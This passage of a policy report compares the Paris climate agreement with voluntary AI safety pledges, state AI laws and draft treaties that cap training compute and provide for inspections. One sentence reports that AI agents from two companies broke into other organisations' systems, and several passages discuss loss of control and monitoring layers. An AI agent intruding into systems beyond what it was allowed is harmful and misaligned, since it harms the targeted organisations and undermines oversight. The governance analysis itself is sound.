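That timing makes it hard to blame the stall on the second withdrawal. For most of the period, the United States was a party to the agreement, with a president who supported it and a target of a 50–52 percent cut. The first withdrawal could still have contributed, since in the simulation described earlier a retreat takes five to ten years to affect other countries' emissions. The pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also came at about this time.

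The world remains far from its goals under all these projections. UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.5 °C without temporarily exceeding that level by more than 0.1 °C. On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8 °C and then fall. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints much of UNEP's summary, that path requires 2035 emissions to be 45 percent below the 2025 level. The plans would cut them by 11–15 percent.

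### Emissions, cheap technology and money

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the data, so UNEP would not say whether emissions had fallen. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) notes that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by 0.4–1.1 percent, while a drop in emissions from land use slightly more than offset the increases elsewhere. Part of that drop came from a milder wildfire season and may not last.

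The G20 countries produce 76 percent of world emissions. Excluding land use, their emissions rose by 0.7 percent in 2025, or roughly 300 million tonnes. The United States added 133 million tonnes, more than any other country, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. By rough arithmetic, emissions from the rest of the G20 rose by only about 0.4 percent.

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. But world emissions grew by only 0.8 percent a year, down from 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2015.

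Cheap clean technology explains part of the slowdown. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all the growth in world demand in 2025, that China and India were installing renewables at record speed, and that electric vehicle sales, helped by cheaper batteries, were at record levels. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for oil and gas exports, also gave importing countries a security reason to use less of both.

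None of this requires the United States to belong to a climate treaty. A country that installs solar panels because they are the cheapest source of power will probably keep installing them whoever is the US president. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf made much the same argument in 2017, and the Chinese and Indian figures support it.

Many countries still need stronger policies to meet their targets. According to the climate scientist Rogelj (2026), those on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would achieve. Russia was in a similar position under Kyoto, when its target was so far above its actual emissions that it could comply without effort. If China meets its target and Brazil misses, Brazil may still have made the greater effort. The number of countries that meet their targets would therefore be a poor measure of delivery. Hooijschuur and colleagues expect current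 policies to leave global emissions in 2035 about 3–4 billion tonnes above the level in countries' plans.

The American exit can affect other countries more directly through money, because many conditional targets depend on it. In its October 2026 report, the secretariat estimated that the new plans would cut world emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or by 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets. Some of that difference depends on whether donors pay. The secretariat's estimate a year earlier was a 10 percent cut, but the two figures are not comparable because the earlier one included the United States and relied on modelling for the many plans that had not yet arrived.

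Developing countries need far more money than the United States pledged to the Green Climate Fund. The draft from Antalya puts the costs listed in their plans at $455–584 billion a year, and their adaptation needs at $305 billion a year until 2035. The $4 billion that the United States cancelled is less than 1 percent of one year of those listed costs. But it was only part of American climate aid, and other donors may find cuts easier to justify after the largest economy has stopped paying.

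It is too early to say how far total climate finance fell in 2025 and 2026, because official totals usually appear about two years late. At COP30 governments agreed to triple finance for adaptation by 2035. A year later in Antalya, developing countries were still pressing for that commitment.

### Two conferences without the United States

At COP30 the parties agreed on a package of decisions, including the adaptation finance goal and indicators for measuring progress on adaptation. UNDP, the UN's development agency, calls the package a hard-fought compromise that reinforced the Paris Agreement.

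COP31 went worse, closing on 22 November 2026, two days late, without the "Antalya Pact", the decision that was meant to set out the conference's main political conclusions. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text referred explicitly to a "transition away from fossil fuels". Many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its weaknesses on finance, but not with that addition.

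Chatterjee and Kung wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that generally supports developing countries in the talks. Their report gives useful detail about the final days, but the same facts allow a different reading. Governments had already agreed at COP28 in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, and Climate Action Tracker argued before COP31 that the conference had to make progress on this. On this reading, the European Union (EU) was asking the others to reaffirm an existing commitment, and those who refused were at least as responsible as the EU for the failure.

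Under a consensus rule, a party that insists on a phrase and a party that rejects it can each block a decision, so the collapse doesn't settle who was being unreasonable. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, spreads the blame more widely, describing growing divisions over fossil fuels, finance, fairness and responsibility for past emissions.

The conference did not fail completely, and Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, reports some positive results. Chatterjee and Kung list decisions on climate finance, adaptation, technology and help for workers affected by the move to cleaner energy, although they consider them weak. The parties failed to agree on several other items:

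- a work programme for cutting emissions faster
- guidance on what NDCs should contain
- the side effects of climate policies on other countries
- the Global Environment Facility, a fund that supports environmental projects
- how the UNFCCC should take decisions

The second item matters most for pledge and review, because plans are easier to compare when they contain the same kinds of information. Under the draft rules of procedure, the parties will return to NDC guidance, the work programme and the decision-making rules at the next conference, but any party can block them again.

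The parties in Antalya disagreed mostly over issues that had divided them before. Developing countries have long argued that richer countries cut emissions too little and pay too little. The European Union's carbon charge on imports also caused anger, but it was European policy. In 2009 a handful of governments used the consensus rule to block adoption of the Copenhagen Accord, which the United States had helped negotiate.

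American absence could still have made agreement harder. Biniaz argues that the United States often brokered compromises, which is consistent with the conference breaking down over a single phrase. American money might also have made developing countries more flexible. But a delegation from the Trump administration would hardly have brokered a deal on fossil fuels.

The United States stayed away from both conferences, yet the parties reached an overall agreement at one of them. This also weakens the case for blaming the exit, because the US absence did not make agreement impossible, although it may have made failure more likely.

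### The missing comparison

Judging how the exit affected other countries requires knowing what they would have promised and done if the United States had stayed. The steady total in Climate Action Tracker's projections isn't enough to establish this, because the total would also have stayed the same if other governments had been about to strengthen their plans and then held back because of the exit.

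The general loss of momentum may have had causes other than the American withdrawal. Energy prices, wars, elections in Europe and American trade policy all changed at about the same time. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that the United States was also using diplomacy to try to make other countries pull back. If a government weakened its plan under such pressure, the cause would be American policy but not necessarily the withdrawal, because the United States can threaten other countries while still a member of the treaty, as it did over shipping.

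The same problem affects claims that the Paris Agreement has succeeded. The Antalya draft declared that the agreement "is working" and cited a fall in expected warming from more than 4 °C in some earlier projections to about 2.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker also credits the agreement with national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. But some of the fall came from cheaper solar and wind power, and it is unclear how much of the price drop was due to the treaty.

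Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by comparing countries that have close ties to the United States with those that have weaker ties. Suppose the first group raised its targets by 10 percentage points on average in 2021 and by 4 in 2025, while the second raised its targets by 9 in 2021 and by 7 in 2025.

| Invented example | Increase in 2021 | Increase in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties to the US | 10 | 4 | −6 |
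| Weaker ties | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Difference | | | −4 |

Both groups slowed, but the first slowed by 4 points more, possibly because of the exit. The 4-point estimate would be too low if the exit also discouraged the second group, and too high if American tariffs hurt the first group's economies more than the second's. Rowan's data on how countries' targets relate to those of their political and trading partners would be a natural starting point.

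Internal documents could provide more direct evidence. If a government adopted a weaker target than its officials had prepared before the American election of November 2024, the documents might show whether ministers discussed the United States or only domestic costs. For conditional targets, researchers could check whether a project lost American money and whether another donor replaced it.

If the United States rejoined in 2029, the next round of plans, due soon afterwards, would offer another test. If the countries closest to the United States then raised their targets more than others, it would suggest they had been holding back while it was out. But to raise them, they would also have to believe that the United States would stay this time.

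## Voluntary AI safety commitments and their holdouts, 2023–2026

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made voluntary promises about AI safety that resemble the Paris Agreement's pledges but are subject to much less review. Companies mostly write their own standards, and no official body regularly compares their promises with what they do. The United States refused to sign one joint statement and Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, but neither refusal led many others to do the same. Competition between companies seems to have weakened their promises more than these refusals did. The European Union and three American states have also passed binding laws, parts of which have yet to take effect.

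| Pledge | Who joined | Who is missing | Who checks | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Most countries | Nobody | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | Each company | None |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and the United Kingdom | Nobody | None |
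| EU code of practice (2025) | About two dozen companies; xAI signed one chapter | Meta | The EU's AI Office | Fines, if the company also breaks the AI Act |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | South Africa and Nigeria, among others | Nobody | None |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies | Microsoft and Amazon | Company teams, boards and hired auditors | None |

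### Bletchley and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight of commercial AI systems, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the companies had not specified who would audit the systems or hold them accountable.

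In November 2023, governments made their own pledge at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both agreed to the declaration, which aimed to increase cooperation on AI safety (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The declaration gave no country a target or a duty to report, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

The closest equivalent to an NDC came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies from regions including the United States, China and the Middle East each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would define the level at which risks from the company's most capable models became intolerable and explain how the company would keep them below it. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the companies also agreed not to develop or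 deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024) also includes a promise to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

Each company chooses its own thresholds. Suppose two companies build equally capable models and both worry that a beginner could use them to make a biological weapon. The first commits to adding safeguards once a model gives a beginner significant help, and the second only once a model can take a beginner through the whole process. If tests show that both models get a beginner halfway, the first company has to add safeguards, but the second can release its model as it is without breaking its commitment. Climate targets have a similar weakness, but everyone can at least measure emissions in tonnes, whereas these companies also choose their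 own tests.

Governments meant to narrow this freedom. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries at Seoul had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and hoped to discuss proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

The companies did more of what they had promised. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the Paris summit, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

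### The two refusals in Paris

France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, wanted to emphasise innovation and investment more than risk. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, contrasts the summit's more than 1,000 participants with the 100 at Bletchley. The final statement set broad priorities, such as wider access to AI, environmental sustainability and coordination in international governance. China was among the signatories, of which CSIS counted 61 and the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60.

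The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation". The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, the prime minister's spokesperson denied knowing the American position, and a government source rejected the idea that Britain was trying to please Washington.

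Some safety advocates also opposed the statement, including the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign because it considered the text too vague.

The Paris statement on AI required almost nothing of its signatories. It set no limits on AI models and no schedule for reviewing what signatories had done. Refusing to sign was therefore not free riding in the usual sense, and a country's choice did not necessarily show how seriously it took AI safety.

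### Europe's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they are complying with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework, assess the risks of each such model and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These requirements are more demanding than the Seoul commitments because a regulator receives the documents and can ask questions about them.

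By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected that other parts would harm innovation. No major Chinese developer signed in that first round.

Meta refused to sign the code but still had to comply with the law and show its compliance in some other way. The Commission warned that companies that had not signed could expect more requests for information. The Act's duties for these models began that August, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later.

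### New Delhi brings the United States back

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported 88 endorsements, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs later reached 92. Fifty-one of the 58 countries on the Canadian list of Paris signatories also endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

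The declaration committed its signatories to very little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions governance, one of the priorities at the Paris AI summit. The Indian government contrasted the outcome with the lack of consensus at earlier summits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. But the American delegation argued against centralised control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, encouraged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology.

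India wanted a summit about access and development, which may explain the weaker text. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a gradual shift across all four summits from existential risk to the practical effects of AI, and that shift had begun before the American refusal. The organisers may also have weakened the text to win the United States back, much as Kyoto's supporters made concessions to Russia, which would fit the wording.

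Companies made separate promises in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages and cultures. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. Better testing could make AI safer for people who don't speak English, but neither promise limits what a company may build. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out risks delegates had discussed in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control.

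### The White House accord

The Trump administration became more interested in testing during 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Pressure grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

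On 29 September the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
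- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation, with only a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

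According to news reports cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Meta had refused the European code a year earlier, so it evidently objected more to that code than to safety pledges in general. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft had also agreed to government testing, so their decision not to sign is weak evidence that they oppose outside checks.

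The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration and the six companies added some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

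These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept part of its promise, which was difficult with the 2023 commitments. But they are mostly for setting up a review, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so one company's minimum could be lower than another's.

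Zuckerberg said that auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The announced commitments do not require companies to publish the audits, whereas governments can question one another's progress reports under the Paris Agreement. A company could therefore keep a damning audit from its rivals and the public, although Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

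### Scores, missed promises and retreats

Researchers have done some of the checking that governments did not do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight promises they had made under Biden. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

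A company that scored zero had disclosed nothing that earned a point, but it may still have acted on its promises. Companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can verify the promises, and only indirectly whether companies kept them.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 of the frameworks that followed Seoul. Their 65 criteria were based partly on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 52 percent. The researchers rated only what companies had written, so a company could score well with a framework that it later ignored.

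CSIS found that many Seoul signatories had complied by the time of the Paris summit. Complying mainly meant publishing a framework, so this finding is consistent with the low scores. Countries' climate plans show the same pattern.

Some companies fell short of even their basic promises. In 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for finishing its framework by about three months. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google denied the accusation. Neither company faced a penalty under the commitments, and no official body ruled on whether Google had broken them.

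Other companies changed the promises themselves. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which dated from 2018. Wildeford notes that it cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. This promise was separate from the Seoul commitments, but two leading signatories later loosened the safety frameworks that Seoul had asked for:

- In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
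- In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone while competitors continued would not make the world safer. It also promised regular public reports on risk, so it weakened its pledge but improved the opportunities for review.

Both companies referred to their rivals' behaviour, which is a clearer sign of reciprocity than anything in the climate record after the American withdrawals. Wildeford calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. But a company could also use its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway, and outsiders cannot reliably tell the difference.

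### Laws and a treaty

Voluntary commitments can prepare the way for binding rules. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines' own safety practices later became the basis of regulation. Courts can also treat common industry practice as evidence of what a careful company would do, so a widely adopted pledge may carry weight in a negligence case.

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to take effect.

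Even then its reach would be limited. It exempts national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research on systems not yet in use. Governments can also choose to apply its rules directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies by other means. A frontier AI developer might therefore notice little difference after its home country ratified it.

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, without each member state passing its own law. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, it also covers providers outside the EU if their systems' outputs affect people inside it. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

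Binding rules can also be delayed, even when no company or country withdraws. In July 2026 an EU amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Some duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028.

Three American states have passed laws that apply to large frontier AI developers. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

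| State law | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo independent audits every year | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |

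California's law makes a developer's voluntary pledges enforceable. The developer writes its own framework, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow that framework. A developer that promises outside testing of every new model and then releases one without it has broken the law. But if it first removes the promise from its framework and publishes its reasons, it can release the next model without outside testing and without being fined for breaking that promise. Canada similarly withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before it could be held to its emissions target.

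The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002 percent of revenue. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation and rises for later ones. The small state fines may still matter because a formal finding can damage a company's reputation or help people who sue it.

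### What the refusals changed

Most of the same countries returned in New Delhi, so the refusals in Paris did not lead others to abandon the summits. Companies still published frameworks the week of the Paris summit, but they had promised to do so nine months earlier and had probably done most of the work before anyone knew that the United States would refuse. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits the government's stated interest in national security and may not have been a response to Washington.

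Meta's refusal offers a slightly better test, because some companies had not yet decided whether to sign. Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Three days later, Anthropic said it would sign, and Google and xAI followed at the end of the month, though xAI accepted only one of the three chapters. Meta's example may have made it easier for xAI to reject the other two, but xAI had its own objections to them. The AI Act probably did much to limit any spread of refusals, because a company that copied Meta would still have had to obey the Act.

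Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord, but this does not seem to have slowed it either. About two months later, the six signatories agreed to deadlines. It is not known whether they will spend less on safety controls because two large competitors did not make the same commitments, and the first audits probably won't be enough to tell.

The evidence so far concerns signatures and published promises. Nobody has shown how a refusal affected how long other companies tested their models, how much they spent on security or how many releases they delayed, and companies keep most of this information private. The refusals in Paris also came three weeks after a change of American president, and rivals were releasing more capable models throughout the period, so even with complete records, any change could have several causes. Researchers could begin by comparing how long each company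 tested its models before and after a rival refused a pledge, if the new auditors collected those figures and the companies let them publish.

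## Flexible or binding rules for keeping AI developers and states in

An AI agreement modelled on Paris would be easy to join and update, but it would offer little protection if a single reckless developer could cause a disaster. Binding limits with inspections are better suited to that danger, and researchers have drafted treaties that would impose them. None of the drafts includes a convincing way to handle the departure of the United States or China.

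### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, calls for a framework "more flexible than a classic treaty" in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026). It would combine voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (2025) is more sceptical but sees some of the same attractions. Together with the climate record, these essays suggest an argument with five premises:

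1. AI's dangers cross borders, so an agreement needs the leading powers and preferably everyone else.
2. The United States and China will join only if they can write their own commitments.
3. The technology changes too fast for a treaty to fix the rules in its text, so members must be able to update their commitments.
4. Regular comparison and criticism will push members to do more.
5. A country that leaves can easily return, so one hostile government need not end its participation for good.

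Few people dispute that the dangers cross borders, and there is good evidence that powerful countries prefer to set their own terms. Harvard International Review notes that negotiated targets probably discouraged the United States from joining Kyoto, and that China has promoted its own AI initiatives instead of signing the Council of Europe's convention. But a text can attract many countries because it asks for little. UNESCO's member states adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by consensus and, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, apply it voluntarily.

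Weak terms also affect the countries that would have accepted stronger ones. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement for every party to bring in the United States, which then left.

The weakest claim is that criticism will strengthen commitments. Harvard International Review notes that governments may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic cited competition when they loosened their safety frameworks, so comparison with rivals can also weaken commitments.

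Letting members rejoin easily is less useful in an AI agreement than in a climate agreement. A country that rejoins the Paris Agreement can resume cutting emissions where it left off, but a developer that trained a dangerous model while outside an AI agreement cannot undo the training by rejoining, especially if others have already copied the model.

Palacio would supplement criticism with testing, limits and verification borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation, and with political bodies that could impose consequences on members that ignored their commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such bodies, so her proposal is less like Paris than its title suggests.

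### The case for verified limits

The case for binding limits starts from distrust, because a government that fears that a rival has a secret AI project has little reason to rely on that rival's own reports.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five sets of security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, which Western governments discovered only when insiders defected. The later Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice.

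However, verification does not keep a major power in. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions. Inspectors found that Iran kept complying at first. It complied less as the sanctions tightened, even though Russia, China and others still supported the deal. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would respect the limits on warheads, but confirming that they did became much harder.

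In each case, one side had accepted limits in exchange for something from the other. Such a bargain gives both sides a reason to comply, but if one leaves, the other has a reason to stop complying. Most climate targets are less vulnerable to this because governments also have domestic reasons to meet them.

Two draft AI treaties apply the lesson about verification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could build powerful models unless tests found an unacceptable risk. Extra oversight would begin once training used more than an amount of computation set by government AI safety institutes. The institutes would also test models during development, and governments would have to halt any project the institutes judged too dangerous. Separate auditors would examine each company's security and management.

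Earlier proposals put the threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This 10,000-fold range is one reason to let a technical body choose the threshold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the training compute of some near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

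Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could not quickly complete a banned run on an undeclared cluster of the permitted size.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how such a treaty should end. Members would cap training computation for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which they could safely raise the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

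| Proposal | Threshold or limit | Inspection | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacio | Thresholds for extra scrutiny, without figures | Independent tests of high-risk systems | No terms |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Set and revised by safety institutes | Model tests, company audits, and routine or surprise visits | No terms |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²² operations; ban above 10²⁴ | Monitored sites; access to suspected sites within 24 hours | 12 months' notice; chips removed or disabled |
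| Finke | A cap on computation, without a figure | Left to other proposals | 4 months' notice, only for extraordinary events |

The inspections in the superintelligence treaty have a serious gap because the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The two countries would form a council that must approve each visit to a suspected site by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence services to supplement the inspections, but intelligence may leave disputes that only a visit could settle.

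### When one developer is enough

Greenhouse gases add up, so if a country with 14 percent of world emissions leaves a climate treaty, every tonne the others cut still helps. Some harms from AI also accumulate, such as unfair decisions about loans or medical care, and pledge and review might work reasonably well for those. People drafting binding AI treaties are more worried about a disaster that one developer could cause alone, for example by losing control of a powerful system.

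Suppose each of six developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year if it follows an agreement's rules, and a 5 percent chance if it does not. If all six comply, the chance of a year without disaster is 0.99 to the sixth power, or 94.1 percent. The joint risk is the remaining 5.9 percent.

| Developers following the rules | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
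| Six | 5.9% | 26% |
| Five | 9.7% | 40% |
| Four | 13.3% | 51% |
| None | 26.5% | 79% |

The first departure adds 3.8 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the other five developers also leave, the risk rises by another 16.8 points. The rules therefore remain valuable after one developer leaves, and a developer that cared only about preventing disaster would have no reason to leave too. It might still leave to avoid losing customers or falling behind.

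If all six developers instead accept looser rules that leave each with a 2 percent risk, the joint risk is 11.4 percent. The strict rules produce a lower joint risk than this if one developer stays out, but a higher one if two do.

The result also depends on how dangerous an outsider is. If a single outsider had a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, the joint risk would be 33.4 percent even if the other five developers followed the strict rules. Loose rules that cut the outsider's risk to 2 percent would be far better. A developer's power to cause a disaster therefore makes its membership more valuable, provided that the rules a reluctant developer accepts reduce its risk. That power does not automatically favour strict rules.

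All the percentages are invented, and the example makes several assumptions:

- The developers are equally dangerous, and their risks stay the same from year to year.
- Following the rules really does reduce the risk to 1 percent.
- The disasters are independent. If all six developers used the same flawed safety method, their failures would tend to coincide and the joint risk would be lower.
- A departure does not make the remaining developers less careful. If the five that stayed hurried to keep up and their risk rose to 2 percent each, the joint risk would be 14.1 percent, although only one had left.

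Researchers also disagree about how likely such disasters are. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed humans at every task. People who consider such an outcome very unlikely have less reason to accept burdensome limits and may reasonably prefer flexible pledges like those in the Paris Agreement.

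### Fewer members, costlier restraint

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. By contrast, the superintelligence proposal by Scher and colleagues treats the United States and China as the two essential members and estimates that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Both descriptions can be right, because few organisations can train the most capable models, but many more can modify and use models that others release.

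A small group of essential members is easier to bring into negotiations, but each member has more power to demand concessions, as Russia did under Kyoto. The group may also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, matching a model that only a leading company can afford to train today would take about 1/243 as much computation.

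AI restraint also has no equivalent to cheap solar power, which countries have reason to install regardless of what the United States does. A company that delays a more capable model gives up revenue, and its government may fear a military disadvantage. Finke describes developers that say they want to slow down but expect rivals to overtake them if they do.

Some precautions do benefit the company that takes them. Good security protects its models from theft, and customers prefer reliable products. But Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model of technology races in which safety investments can increase risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

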